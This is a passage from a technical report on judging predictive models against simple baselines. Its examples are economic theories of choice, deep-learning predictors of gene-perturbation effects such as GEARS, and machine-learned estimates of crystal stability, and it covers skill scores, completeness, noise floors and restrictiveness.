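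Correlation gives model C credit because it ignores the size of the predicted departures. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, studied the anomaly correlation by splitting a skill score against climatology into separate terms. A split of this kind follows from the identity for MSE in the previous section. If the observed departures average zero, then

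Skill score = r² − (r − ŝ/s)² − (m/s)²

Here r is the correlation of departures, s and ŝ are the standard deviations of the observed and predicted departures, and m is the average predicted departure. For model C, r² is 1/3. Its predicted departures are 1.15 times as spread out as the observed ones, but the ideal ratio for this correlation is 0.58, so the second term is also 1/3 and cancels the first. Halving all of model C's predicted departures lowers its MSE from 3 to 2 and raises its skill score to 0.33, the same as model B's.

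The correlation of departures therefore shows how much skill a model could have if someone corrected the size and average of its departures. A skill score shows how much skill it has without that correction, so both are worth reporting.

R² on the departures is another deviation score. When the observed departures average zero, it equals the skill score against the same baseline, so it is 0 for both A and C. Separating them requires a measure that ignores the size of the departures, not just one that subtracts the baseline.

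Models B and C both score 0.58, although B misses half of the deviation's variance and C misses none. Researchers have to look at particular kinds of departure to tell the two models apart.

### How complete are theories of human behaviour?

In economics, Fudenberg and colleagues tested completeness on three data sets from experiments in which many people responded to each problem. They estimated the noise floor by table lookup, which predicts that a new response to a problem will match the average (or most common) response to that problem in the training data. They measured all errors by tenfold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

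In the lottery data, 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. Half the lotteries involved losses. For each lottery, the students named a certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money they considered as good as the gamble. The data contain 8,906 valuations. The baseline was the lottery's expected value, the average payout over many plays. Expected utility theory adds one parameter for people's attitude to risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four parameters in this version and allows for people treating gains and losses differently and misjudging probabilities.

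The second task was to predict which of three actions people choose in a simple game they have not played before. The data were 23,137 choices in 486 games, and participants got no feedback between games. The baseline was a random guess, which is wrong two thirds of the time. The theory, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best response to random play, and more sophisticated players respond to the mix of players below them.

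For the third task, participants on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk tried to imitate a fair coin by writing strings of eight coin flips. The researchers excluded people who kept repeating the same string, which left 471 participants and 21,975 strings. The models predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a probability of 0.5 results in an MSE of exactly 0.25. In the theories of Rabin (2002) and Rabin and Vayanos (2010), people expect short sequences to balance out, so heads becomes less likely after heads.

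| Task and theory | Baseline's error | Theory's error | Lookup error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Lotteries, cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games with no clearly inferior action | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games with a much better joint outcome that the theory's players would miss | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
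| Games where one action is far better against random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Coin flips, Rabin | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.2441 | 10% |
| Coin flips, Rabin and Vayanos | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Prospect theory's skill score on the lotteries is only 0.35, but the lookup table's is 0.37, so the theory has little room to improve with the same inputs. People disagree about what a lottery is worth, and a formula that uses only the prizes and probabilities can't predict who will name which amount. Much better predictions would need new inputs, such as information about the person. This result is for these lotteries only, and Fudenberg and colleagues warn that the theory might do less well on gambles with more than two outcomes.

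The theory is about equally complete in the two groups of games, although it is wrong in 49% of choices in one and 44% in the other. People's choices in the second group are also more predictable, so the lower raw error there does not show that the theory suits those games better.

For the coin flips, even the lookup table has a skill score of just 0.02, because people are fairly good at imitating a coin. Their strings still contain patterns. Kleinberg and colleagues found that participants wrote heads 60% of the time after tails, heads, tails. The 2019 study also tried a much smaller lookup table whose only input was the number of heads in the first seven flips. It was 59% complete, compared with 14% for the better theory. The theories already had the inputs they needed but combined them poorly. The 14% figure is rough, because the theory's gain over guessing was 0.0008, with a standard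 error of 0.0007.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews several comparisons of theories with flexible machine-learning models, and the results vary just as widely. Theories came close to the best predictions for the average rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and for some choices between risky options, but fell far short for lotteries with unknown probabilities. In one repeated game, a leading theory of how players learn was only about 30% complete. Its successor matched the best machine-learning model after researchers noticed that players sorted their actions into two classes and tended to alternate within each class.

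### Estimating the noise floor

To calculate excess risk or completeness, researchers have to estimate the noise floor, most directly by measuring the same case repeatedly. Two outcomes with the same inputs differ only by noise, so half the average squared difference between them estimates the noise variance. In the worked example, these differences would have a variance of 2, and half of that is the correct floor of 1.

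One of the Zurich lotteries Einsiedler describes pays 20 Swiss francs with a probability of 95% and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 19 francs. The 179 students valued it at 15.16 francs on average, with a standard deviation of 4.26. If the expected value is the baseline, the deviation is −3.84 francs and the noise floor is 4.26², or about 18.1. The baseline's MSE is the squared deviation plus the noise floor, about 14.7 + 18.1 = 32.9.

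Most of this "noise" probably comes from differences between people, so the floor would be lower for a model that used information about each person. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, the lookup error was 55.45 instead of 65.58, though on a smaller test set.

Table lookup applies the same idea to a whole data set, but it overestimates the floor when each input has few outcomes. An average of n outcomes has a variance of σ²/n around the true mean, where σ² is the noise variance. The expected error of the lookup table is therefore σ²(1 + 1/n), which is above the floor of σ².

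In the coin-flip data, there are 128 possible sequences of seven flips. The lookup error was 0.2441 with the full data set, 0.2458 with a random half, and 0.2592, worse than guessing, with a tenth. These figures fit the formula well if the true floor is about 0.2425, which would put the completeness of the better theory at about 11% instead of 14%.

In many data sets, including those on electricity demand, hardly any input occurs twice. Researchers can then train a flexible model, such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees, and use its error to estimate the floor. For the lotteries and coin flips, the error of decision trees was very close to that of table lookup. On the first group of games in the table, the trees did worse, with an error of 0.45 compared with 0.41 for table lookup. Using the trees' error as the floor there would have raised the theory's measured completeness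 from 68% to about 81%. The expected error of a learned model can't be below the floor, so this method tends to make theories look more complete than they are. Liang suggests checking how much the flexible model's error falls as it gets more data.

The next table shows how an error in the floor affects the results for model B, whose MSE is 2 and whose baseline has an MSE of 3. The true floor is 1.

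| Estimated noise floor | Excess risk of B | Completeness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.00 |

If the estimate of irreducible error is too high, researchers may stop looking for patterns that are still there. A completeness above 1 or a negative excess risk is a clear sign that the estimate is too high, but with an estimate of 2 neither appears, and model B seems perfect. An estimate above the baseline's error makes the denominator of completeness negative. For example, using the lookup error from a tenth of the coin-flip data as the estimate would give the better theory a completeness of about −9%, even though it beats the baseline.

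If the estimated floor is too low, researchers may waste effort on noise that no model can predict from the inputs. The estimate can be too low when repeated measurements share an error. Two readings from the same faulty meter contain the same fault, so the difference between them does not show it. The estimate is also too low when researchers get it by testing a lookup table on its own training data. In the extreme case, each input has one outcome, so the table reproduces every outcome and the estimated floor is zero.

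### Restrictiveness

A theory can be nearly complete because it captures the right pattern or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. Cross-validation does not distinguish these two explanations, because a flexible model with plenty of data also predicts new cases of the same kind well. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang proposed a companion measure, restrictiveness, which uses synthetic data.

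They first define a set of eligible patterns. For lotteries, a certainty equivalent must lie between the two prizes, and a clearly better lottery must get a higher value. They then draw patterns at random from this set, fit the model to each one as closely as possible, and compute

Restrictiveness = (model's average distance from the patterns) / (baseline's average distance from the patterns)

A model that can match every pattern has a restrictiveness of 0, and one that fits the patterns no better than the baseline has a restrictiveness of 1. The best theory would be both complete and restrictive, because it would fit real behaviour but not invented behaviour.

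An earlier measure, from Selten (1991), is the share of possible data sets that a theory fits exactly. To show how it differs from restrictiveness, the researchers use a toy problem with two inputs and an outcome between 0 and 1. One model requires a higher outcome for the second input than for the first. Another divides the possible pairs of outcomes into a checkerboard and allows every other square. Each fits half of all data sets exactly. But the checkerboard model also comes very close to fitting the other half, so its restrictiveness is only about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first model.

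For the 25 Zurich lotteries that involve gains, prospect theory with three parameters was 95% complete, but its restrictiveness was only 0.28. It could have fitted most sensible patterns of behaviour, so its success on these lotteries is weaker evidence for its account of how people think. Disappointment aversion, a two-parameter theory in which people especially dislike results below what they would have accepted for certain, was more restrictive, at 0.47, but only 27% complete. Restrictiveness depends on the problem, and according to Liang, prospect theory rules out more when lotteries have more possible outcomes.

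Neither of these theories beats the other on both measures, and Fudenberg, Gao and Liang leave the trade-off to the researcher's judgement. Cueva's rule is to treat each theory as a code for the data and prefer the one that gives the shortest total description, including a penalty for the range of data sets the theory could have fitted. Completeness then becomes the share of the possible compression that a theory achieves.

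Cueva tested the rule on simulated valuations of 50 lotteries, generated by either expected utility or dual theory, in which people distort probabilities but value money in proportion to its amount. Each theory had two parameters, but dual theory was much more flexible, with a penalty of 5.12 against 1.88 for expected utility. When expected utility had generated the data, AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that measure flexibility only by counting parameters, picked the right theory in 48% of simulations. Cross-validation did so in 68% and Cueva's rule in 99%. All of them did well when dual theory had generated the data. On the real Zurich data, the rule favoured simpler models with distorted probabilities over richer versions of prospect theory.

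Completeness is usually calculated for the best-fitting version of a theory, whose parameters come from the same experiment as the test data. Einsiedler instead drew parameter values from a distribution based on earlier studies and averaged the errors of the resulting predictions. Her baseline was the midpoint between the two prizes. With this method, completeness on the 25 lotteries with gains fell from 0.972 to 0.641 for prospect theory, from 0.616 to 0.521 for expected utility, and from 0.626 to 0.020 for disappointment aversion. The earlier studies included the Zurich experiment itself, but it was one of 166 papers in the analysis behind the values for prospect theory and expected utility.

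When Einsiedler drew prospect theory's parameters evenly from their whole permitted range, the theory's completeness was −0.495, so a typical draw was much worse than the midpoint. Averaging the draws' predictions into one gave a completeness of 0.811. The difference comes from the spread of the predictions, which adds to the draws' average squared error but cancels out when we average the predictions first.

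A theory or model that does well in one experiment may not do well in another. Liang describes a study in which flexible machine-learning models predicted risky choices better than economic theories within an experiment, but worse when the researchers trained them on one experiment and tested them on another. The theories' advantage appeared when the two experiments used different lotteries, so that the models had to extrapolate.

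## Predicting gene perturbations: near-perfect scores without the effects

Cell biology provides some of the clearest evidence that a model can match a baseline and still miss the departures from it. Researchers in this field try to predict how a cell responds when they switch a gene off or increase its activity.

A gene's expression is the amount of RNA a cell makes from it. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn one or two genes down (CRISPR interference) or up (CRISPR activation) in many thousands of cells. Biologists call this change a perturbation. The researchers then measure the expression of thousands of other genes in each cell. The measurement destroys the cell, so they can't observe the same cell before and after a perturbation. Instead, they average each gene's expression across cells that had the same perturbation and compare it with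 the average in untreated control cells.

These experiments are expensive, and the number of possible ones grows quickly. A widely used data set that Thomas Norman and colleagues published in 2019 covers 131 pairs of genes, but 102 genes make 5,151 pairs. A model that could predict the untested ones would help biologists choose which experiments to run. It takes the control cells and the names of the genes to perturb, and outputs an average profile with one value per gene.

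The obvious baseline is the control profile, which is nearly right for most genes, and the deviation is the change from control.

### Whole profiles and changes

Roohani, Huang and Leskovec introduced the neural network GEARS in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023). GEARS learns a list of numbers for each gene and combines it with the lists of related genes. It finds these in two gene networks, one linking genes whose expression rises and falls together and the other linking genes that share biological pathways. This lets it make predictions about genes that nobody has perturbed. It predicts a change in each gene's expression and adds it to the expression of a control cell.

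The correlations mentioned earlier, 0.977 on whole profiles and 0.076 on changes, come from GEARS. Junhui Gao trained it on a screen of K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, and tested it on 509 held-out perturbations and 5,000 genes. For comparison, Gao averaged the changes over all training perturbations and predicted that average for every test perturbation. This baseline reached a correlation of 0.267 on the changes, 3.5 times that of GEARS, and 0.986 on whole profiles, slightly higher than GEARS.

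Other measures gave similar results. GEARS predicted the direction of change correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On average, its predicted top 20 genes included 1.19 of the 20 that responded most to a perturbation. Predicting the average change did no better on this last measure.

Gao used only 30 cells per condition because of limited computer memory. With all 310,000 cells, the average change scored 0.251, close to the original figure, but Gao did not rerun GEARS on the full data.

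A study with more models and data sets found a similar result. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, tested GEARS and scGPT, a model pretrained on single-cell data that can be adapted to new tasks. They trained each model ten times on each of three data sets. Predicting the mean expression of all perturbed training cells gave a higher correlation between predicted and measured changes in expression than either model, by 0.07 for GEARS and 0.10 for scGPT. When they counted only the 20 genes that responded most, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

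Wong and colleagues attribute the mean's success to the similarity among perturbed cells. Apart from the targeted gene, cells with one perturbation look much like cells with another, so the average perturbed profile resembles them all. But the mean is useless for telling perturbations apart, because it gives the same prediction for each. A later section covers the disagreement over whether to subtract the control profile or this average perturbed profile.

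### Why whole-profile correlation is so high

Gao's explanation uses variances. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of control expression across genes, and let σ_p and σ_o be those of the predicted and observed changes. If the changes are unrelated to the control levels and to each other, the correlation between the whole profiles is:

r ≈ σ_c² / √[(σ_c² + σ_p²)(σ_c² + σ_o²)]

In the K562 screen, σ_c is about 0.8 and a typical change has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the formula gives 0.64 / 0.6425, or about 0.996.

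That is the score of a model whose predicted changes are the right size but fall on the wrong genes. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts no change scores about 0.998 and a perfect model scores 1, so the scores of useful and useless models can differ by only a few thousandths. GEARS scored 0.977, lower than either useless model, and Gao attributes the difference to small errors in the ordinary level of each gene.

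Scores are also high because even responsive genes differ from one another in expression far more than they change. Gao sorted the genes into ten groups by how strongly they respond. In the most responsive group, the correlation between predicted and observed expression was still about 0.98, while GEARS's correlation on the changes was between 0.03 and 0.25 across the ten groups. Testing only on responsive genes therefore does not remove the problem unless the researcher also subtracts the control profile.

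The size of the gap depends on the data. On 107 held-out conditions from the Norman screen, which turns genes up, Gao reports correlations for GEARS of 0.877 on whole profiles and 0.548 on changes. Another table in the same paper has 0.986 and 0.565. Gao attributes the difference between datasets to turning genes up having stronger and more consistent effects than turning them down.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because evaluations differ in whether they score all genes or only responsive ones, and in whether they subtract a baseline. *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models* (Rubbi, Di Francesco and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 influential methods and found that no two used the same evaluation protocol.

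### Training on the change directly

If the objective is at fault, a better one should help. GEARS's standard objective already penalises changes in the wrong direction. Gao added a term that rewards correlation between the predicted and observed changes:

objective = MSE + λ × (1 − correlation of changes)

With λ = 3, the correlation on the changes rose from 0.076 to 0.179. Gao then tried a second step that finds, for each test perturbation, the training perturbations with the most similar predicted changes, averages their observed changes and blends that average with the model's prediction. A third addition to the objective penalised errors in the size of the 20 largest changes.

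| Method | Whole profile | Change | Right direction | Top 20 genes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same average change every time | 0.986 | 0.267 | 57% | 1.19 |
| GEARS | 0.977 | 0.076 | 52% | 1.19 |
| GEARS trained on the change | 0.966 | 0.179 | 68% | 1.52 |
| The same, with similar perturbations | 0.982 | 0.217 | 66% | 1.82 |
| The same, with the penalty on size | 0.983 | 0.261 | 77% | 2.73 |

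The first two columns are correlations. The last row is an average over three training runs, and the correlation on the changes had a standard deviation of 0.038 between runs. The best variant therefore does about as well on correlation as predicting the average change, and it is clearly better at finding the right genes, although it still misses more than 17 of the 20. Training on the change also made the whole-profile score slightly worse, so a developer choosing between models by that score would have picked the wrong one.

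Gao also calculated that the correlation would be 0.592 if the second step chose similar perturbations by their true changes, which are unknown when the prediction is made. The training data therefore contain close matches for many test perturbations, but GEARS's predictions are too inaccurate to identify them.

Gao also applied models trained on the K562 screen to eight conditions from the Norman screen without retraining. The version trained on the change reached a correlation of 0.328, against 0.070 for the average change. Gao presents this as transfer to a different cell line, lung cancer, but the Norman cells are also K562, and a processed copy of the data labels them incorrectly. The test still shows some transfer from turning genes down to turning them up, though on very few conditions.

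Some newer models have much higher correlations on the change, around 0.7, and Gao credits their training objectives. The comparison is unfair for at least one of them. *P2P* (Yang and Su, 2026) reports 0.702 on K562, but its model has access to training cells with the same perturbation as the test cells. At the start of training, the model puts about 75% of the weight on the average effect in those cells. Predicting a response it has already seen in other cells is much easier than predicting the response to a new perturbation.

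### Two genes at once

When researchers perturb two genes together, and already know what each does alone, they have a better baseline than the control profile. They can add the two effects. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested models against both rules. If y₀ is the control profile and y_A and y_B are the profiles after perturbing gene A or gene B alone, the rules are:

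- No change: ŷ = y₀
- Additive: ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Expression is on a logarithmic scale, so adding two effects multiplies their expression ratios. If one perturbation doubles a gene's expression and the other triples it, the additive rule predicts a sixfold increase from the two together.

They compared seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, pretrained on large collections of cells: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The other two were GEARS and CPA. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear step that turned their outputs into expression values.

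Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used 100 single perturbations and 124 pairs from the Norman screen. They trained each model on all the single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, tested it on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured the distance between predicted and observed expression over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule, even though the rule uses no data on pairs. The result was the same for other sets of genes and for correlation on the changes. To avoid handicapping any model, the researchers asked the original developers to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction that made its results worse, so the researchers kept the original version. However, they limited training to three days, which allowed scFoundation only five passes through the data.

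The additive rule is a hard baseline to beat on these data. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* suggests, plausibly, that this is because the combined effect is close to the sum of the single effects for many perturbation pairs and many highly expressed genes.

Genes that nobody has perturbed have no single effects to add, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the mean of the training perturbations and a simple linear model as baselines for this case, which they tested on three other data sets. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline. The only approach that consistently beat all the others was a linear model that had learned from a separate perturbation screen how perturbations resemble one another. Pretraining on perturbation data thus helped more than pretraining on large atlases of ordinary cells.

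All four data sets come from a small range of cell lines, so the results could differ in other kinds of cells. The researchers also did not remove perturbations that may have failed to affect their target gene.

### Genetic interactions as deviations

The additive rule also lets biologists define a genetic interaction as a combined effect that differs from the sum of the single effects. In this report's notation, the additive prediction is the baseline b(x) and the interaction is the deviation d(x). Predicting d(x) is a stricter test than predicting the change from control, because a model gets no credit for knowing what each gene does alone.

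Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues calculated the difference between observed expression and the additive prediction for each of 124 pairs and 1,000 genes, 124,000 values in all. Most formed a narrow peak around zero, and the rest formed a long tail on either side. They treated the peak as noise and counted values too far out to belong to it as interactions. They found 5,035 interactions, about 4% of the total, at a false discovery rate of 5%, meaning that they expect about one in 20 of these to be noise.

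Suppose that two perturbations raise a gene's expression by 1.0 and 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, so that the additive prediction is +1.5. The researchers sorted interactions as follows:

| Class | Example of the combined effect | Share of all 124,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Buffering: smaller than the sum | +0.9 | 2.3% |
| Synergistic: larger than the sum | +2.2 | 0.6% |
| Opposite: the other direction | −0.4 | none |

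The remaining 1.2% or so were cases where the two single effects had different signs.

To score a model, the researchers subtracted the additive prediction from the model's prediction and counted a predicted interaction wherever the difference exceeded a threshold. They then varied the threshold and compared the share of true interactions found with the share of false alarms. They could not score the additive rule this way because it never predicts an interaction.

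The no-change rule could predict interactions. It always predicts the control level, so its difference from the additive prediction is minus the sum of the single effects. In the example, it predicts 0 where the additive rule predicts 1.5, which counts as a strong buffering interaction. The rule therefore flags every gene that responds strongly to the single perturbations. It uses no information about how the two genes interact, but buffering is a fair guess because most real interactions are buffering.

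None of the seven models found interactions better than this rule, perhaps because most of them predicted too little variation between perturbations. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary from one perturbation to another, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the measurements did. A model that predicts too small a change for every pair will appear to predict buffering everywhere, just as the no-change rule does. All the models mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and were seldom correct when they did.

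*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Ziyuan Gao, 2026) provides evidence that the interactions were not mostly noise, which no model could have learned. In the Norman data, four patterns account for half of the variance of the interactions and 21 account for 90%. Pure noise would be spread more evenly. The interactions also made up 68% of the total effect by size, but this figure is probably too high, because each interaction is calculated from three measured profiles and contains the noise of all three.

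Ziyuan Gao also split each model's prediction into the sum of the measured single effects and whatever the model added to it. GEARS's additions made its predictions worse. The more its prediction differed from the sum, the larger its error, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On the pair CEBPE and CEBPA, the mean absolute error was 0.036 for the additive rule and 0.096 for GEARS. Removing the network of genes that rise and fall together cut GEARS's average error from 0.0336 to 0.0228, still above the additive rule's 0.0142.

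The same problem appears outside cell profiles. In *BEND 2.0* (2026), a DNA model's predictions for double mutations had a correlation of 0.500 with the measured effects, but only 0.046 for the part left after subtracting the effects of the two single mutations.

### What the developers of GEARS reported

Roohani and colleagues had reported good results on this kind of effect. They defined five types of interaction, including synergy, redundancy and neomorphism, where the combined effect is unlike what the single perturbations suggest. They scored each pair of genes for each type, once from the measured profile and once from the predicted one. For synergy, neomorphism and redundancy, the R² between the two scores was about 0.4 for GEARS and about 0 for CPA.

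They also ranked the pairs by predicted score and checked how many of the top ten truly showed the interaction. GEARS did more than 40% better than the other methods on four of the five interaction types.

These results can be correct even though GEARS does not beat the no-change rule in the later benchmark. Roohani and colleagues gave each pair of genes one score per interaction type, while Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked which of 1,000 genes depart from the sum, and in which pairs. A model may correctly predict that two genes reinforce each other overall and still be wrong about which genes show the extra response. The overall prediction is useful for choosing pairs for an experiment, and the gene-level prediction for learning what will happen in the cell.

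The comparisons also differ. Roohani and colleagues compared GEARS with CPA, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found particularly uncompetitive on gene pairs, so a 40% improvement over it may still leave a model behind a simple rule. Roohani and colleagues did measure correlation on the change from control, and for single genes GEARS's correlation was more than twice that of other methods. But they did not include the average change, the baseline that later beat GEARS.

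The choice of genes also has some effect, but it does not reverse the result. Roohani and colleagues measured squared error on the 20 genes that respond most. In Ziyuan Gao's tests on pairs, GEARS beat the additive rule in none of 75 evaluations when all genes were counted, and in 25% of them when only the top 20 were.

Finally, GEARS can predict the effects of perturbing pairs in which one or both genes have never been perturbed alone. The additive rule can't do this, so the benchmark on pairs does not test what may be the model's most useful feature. Roohani and colleagues reported their largest gain over other methods, 53%, for pairs where both genes were new.

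### Models that beat the simple rules

Since then, several models have modestly outperformed the additive rule. The largest test set is in *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026), which trained a fairly simple neural network on single perturbations and tested it on 111 pairs from the Norman screen. To predict a pair, the model applies the first perturbation to a control cell and the second to the predicted result, then repeats this in the opposite order and averages the two predictions. Because the second effect depends on the state the first one produced, the predicted combined effect can differ from the sum of the two single effects.

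OCCAM's correlation on the change was 0.853, compared with 0.833 for the additive rule, and its mean absolute error was 16% lower. Its lead in correlation was 0.026 on pairs that depart strongly from the sum and 0.013 on pairs that are nearly additive. This suggests that the model has learned something about interactions, although the additive rule also leaves more room for improvement on the strongly non-additive pairs.

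A lower error than the additive rule does not prove this on its own. Ziyuan Gao found that ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its estimates towards zero, beat the additive rule in 60 of 75 evaluations on the Norman data. Shrinking could help for two mundane reasons. Most interactions are buffering, so the sum tends to be too large, and the sum also adds up the noise in the measured single effects. Testing a model against a slightly reduced sum would show how much of its gain comes from shrinking.

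The table gives the skill score of four methods, with the additive rule as the reference. The tests used different genes and pairs, so only the last column is roughly comparable.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Additive rule's error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEARS, in Ziyuan Gao's test | 0.0336 | 0.0142 | −1.37 |
| Ridge regression, in the same test | 0.0118 | 0.0142 | 0.17 |
| scBIG++ | 0.0546 | 0.0508 | −0.07 |
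| OCCAM | 0.01225 | 0.01465 | 0.16 |

The third row comes from *scBIG++* (2026), which also shows how selected examples can mislead. Over all 32 test pairs, the model's average error was about 7% higher than the additive rule's, but the model did much better than the rule on one pair from the validation set. When researchers activate the gene CEBPE alone, a score for the activity of myeloid genes (typical of certain white blood cells) is 0.988. When they activate PTPN12 as well, the score falls to 0.344. The model predicts 0.392 for the pair, while the additive rule predicts 0.948.

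Other models show gains for particular kinds of interaction. In *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, the model improved most on the additive rule for neomorphic pairs, and was on par with it where one or both single effects already explain the combined effect. *Predicting transcriptional interactions with GrnPFN* (2026) describes a model that predicts only the residual beyond the additive prediction, so reproducing the single effects does not raise its score.

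The average effect remains hard to beat for single-gene perturbations. *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects* (Zhu and Jerby, 2025) reports that its model outperforms GEARS and scGPT on new perturbations, but both of those models had done worse than the mean. In one test in *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), a baseline that averages perturbation effects still had a higher correlation on the change in expression than any learned model.

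OCCAM distinguished perturbations better than such baselines, even in cell lines it had not trained on, including the stem cells of the Virtual Cell Challenge, a competition covered in a later section. But Bendidi and colleagues note that its predictions of expression levels in those cells were not accurate.

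## Crystals, cancer drugs, weather and time series

In gene expression and several other fields, a simple baseline accounts for most of the outcome. For four of the others, the table lists the baseline, the deviation from it, and a headline score that can look good even when a model has learned only the baseline.

| Field | Baseline | Deviation | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals | Energy of the competing compounds | How far the crystal's energy lies above or below that | Error in formation energy |
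| Cancer drugs | The drug's average effect | How unusually sensitive or resistant one tumour is | Correlation over all pairs of drugs and tumours |
| Weather | The normal for the place and date | Departure from normal | Error or correlation over all days and places |
| Prices | The latest price | The change since then | R² on price levels |

### Crystals

A crystal's formation energy is its energy relative to that of the pure elements it contains. Chemists give it in electronvolts (eV) per atom, and a negative value means the crystal has less energy than the separate elements. Such a crystal can still be unstable if it can break down into other compounds of the same elements. Stability depends on the decomposition energy, which is the crystal's formation energy minus that of the lowest-energy mix of competitors with the same overall composition.

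Suppose elements A and B form two stable compounds, A₂B and AB₂, with formation energies of −1.60 and −1.80 eV per atom. A chemist proposes a new compound, AB, whose true formation energy is −1.67. An equal mix of A₂B and AB₂ has the same composition as AB and an energy of −1.70, which is the baseline. The deviation is +0.03, so AB is unstable.

Suppose a model predicts −1.72 for AB and is exactly right about the other two compounds. Its error is 0.05 eV, only 3% of the formation energy, but its predicted decomposition energy is −0.02, so it wrongly labels AB as stable. If the model had also placed A₂B and AB₂ 0.05 eV too low, the errors would have cancelled, giving the correct decomposition energy of +0.03.

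Density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for calculating such energies from quantum mechanics, benefits from this cancellation. *The role of decomposition reactions in assessing first-principles predictions of solid stability* (Bartel, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) compared a common version of DFT with experiment. The formation energies of 1,012 compounds differed by 0.196 eV per atom on average, but the decomposition energies of 231 reactions in which all the competitors were compounds differed by only about 0.035 eV. Formation and decomposition energies are the same only when decomposition into pure elements alone decides stability, which was the case for just 3% of 56,791 compounds in the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results.

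Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020), in *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*, asked whether machine-learning models benefit in the same way. In their DFT data for 85,014 compositions, formation energies averaged −1.42 eV per atom and typically differed from that average by 0.95, while decomposition energies averaged 0.06 and typically differed by 0.12. An error of 0.1 eV per atom is therefore small compared with the variation in formation energies but nearly as large as the variation in decomposition energies.

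They tested five published models that use only the chemical formula, plus a simple model that uses the fraction of each element. The published models' errors in formation energy were 27 to 74% lower than the simple model's. On decomposition energy, four of the five barely improved on the simple model, with mean absolute errors of about 0.10 to 0.14 eV. Predicting 0.06 eV for every compound would have given an error of about 0.12 eV.

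The results were similar when the models classified compounds as stable or unstable. Since 60% of the compounds were unstable, labeling them all unstable would be right 60% of the time. Five of the six models were right 58 to 65% of the time, and the neural network Roost reached 76%.

In a harder test, closer to real discovery, the researchers removed 267 compounds of lithium, manganese, oxygen and one other transition metal from the training data. These are candidates for battery cathodes, and only nine are stable. All the models predicted formation energies more accurately for this group than for the full data set, yet none of the formula-only models found more than three of the nine. The one that found three also labeled 24 unstable compounds as stable. A seventh model, CGCNN, which also uses the arrangement of the atoms, found five and labeled six unstable compounds as stable. But its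 input was the final atomic arrangement from DFT, which a chemist looking for new materials would not have.

Training on the deviation helped in the gene experiments, but here it made the results worse. When Bartel and colleagues trained the formula-only models directly on decomposition energy, every model classified all 267 compounds as unstable. Decomposition energy is hard to learn from one formula at a time because it depends on both the crystal and its competitors, and it changes whenever someone discovers a new competitor.

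Models that use atomic structure have improved a great deal since then. The main test is Matbench Discovery, which Riebesell and colleagues published in 2025. It contains about 257,000 candidate crystals, according to *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025). A model must work out each crystal's final atomic arrangement itself, so it does not get CGCNN's advantage. It then predicts the crystal's formation energy, which the benchmark compares with the energy of competing compounds in the Materials Project.

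*CrystalJev* (2026) explains that the competitors' energies are fixed DFT values. Subtracting them leaves the mean absolute error unchanged, so the benchmark needs another score to show whether a model predicts stability correctly. It uses F1, which combines the share of the model's "stable" labels that are correct with the share of stable crystals that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

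In March 2026 *MatRIS* (2026) reported an F1 of 0.847 on the track that restricts training data. By November the best score on the benchmark was 0.935, according to *ILMlip* (2026), whose own models scored between 0.75 and 0.91 depending on their size. These figures are not comparable with those from 2020 because the candidates differ, but today's best models clearly learn the small differences that decide stability. "Stable" here means stable according to DFT at absolute zero, so even an F1 of 1 would not guarantee that chemists could make the crystals a model predicts to be stable.

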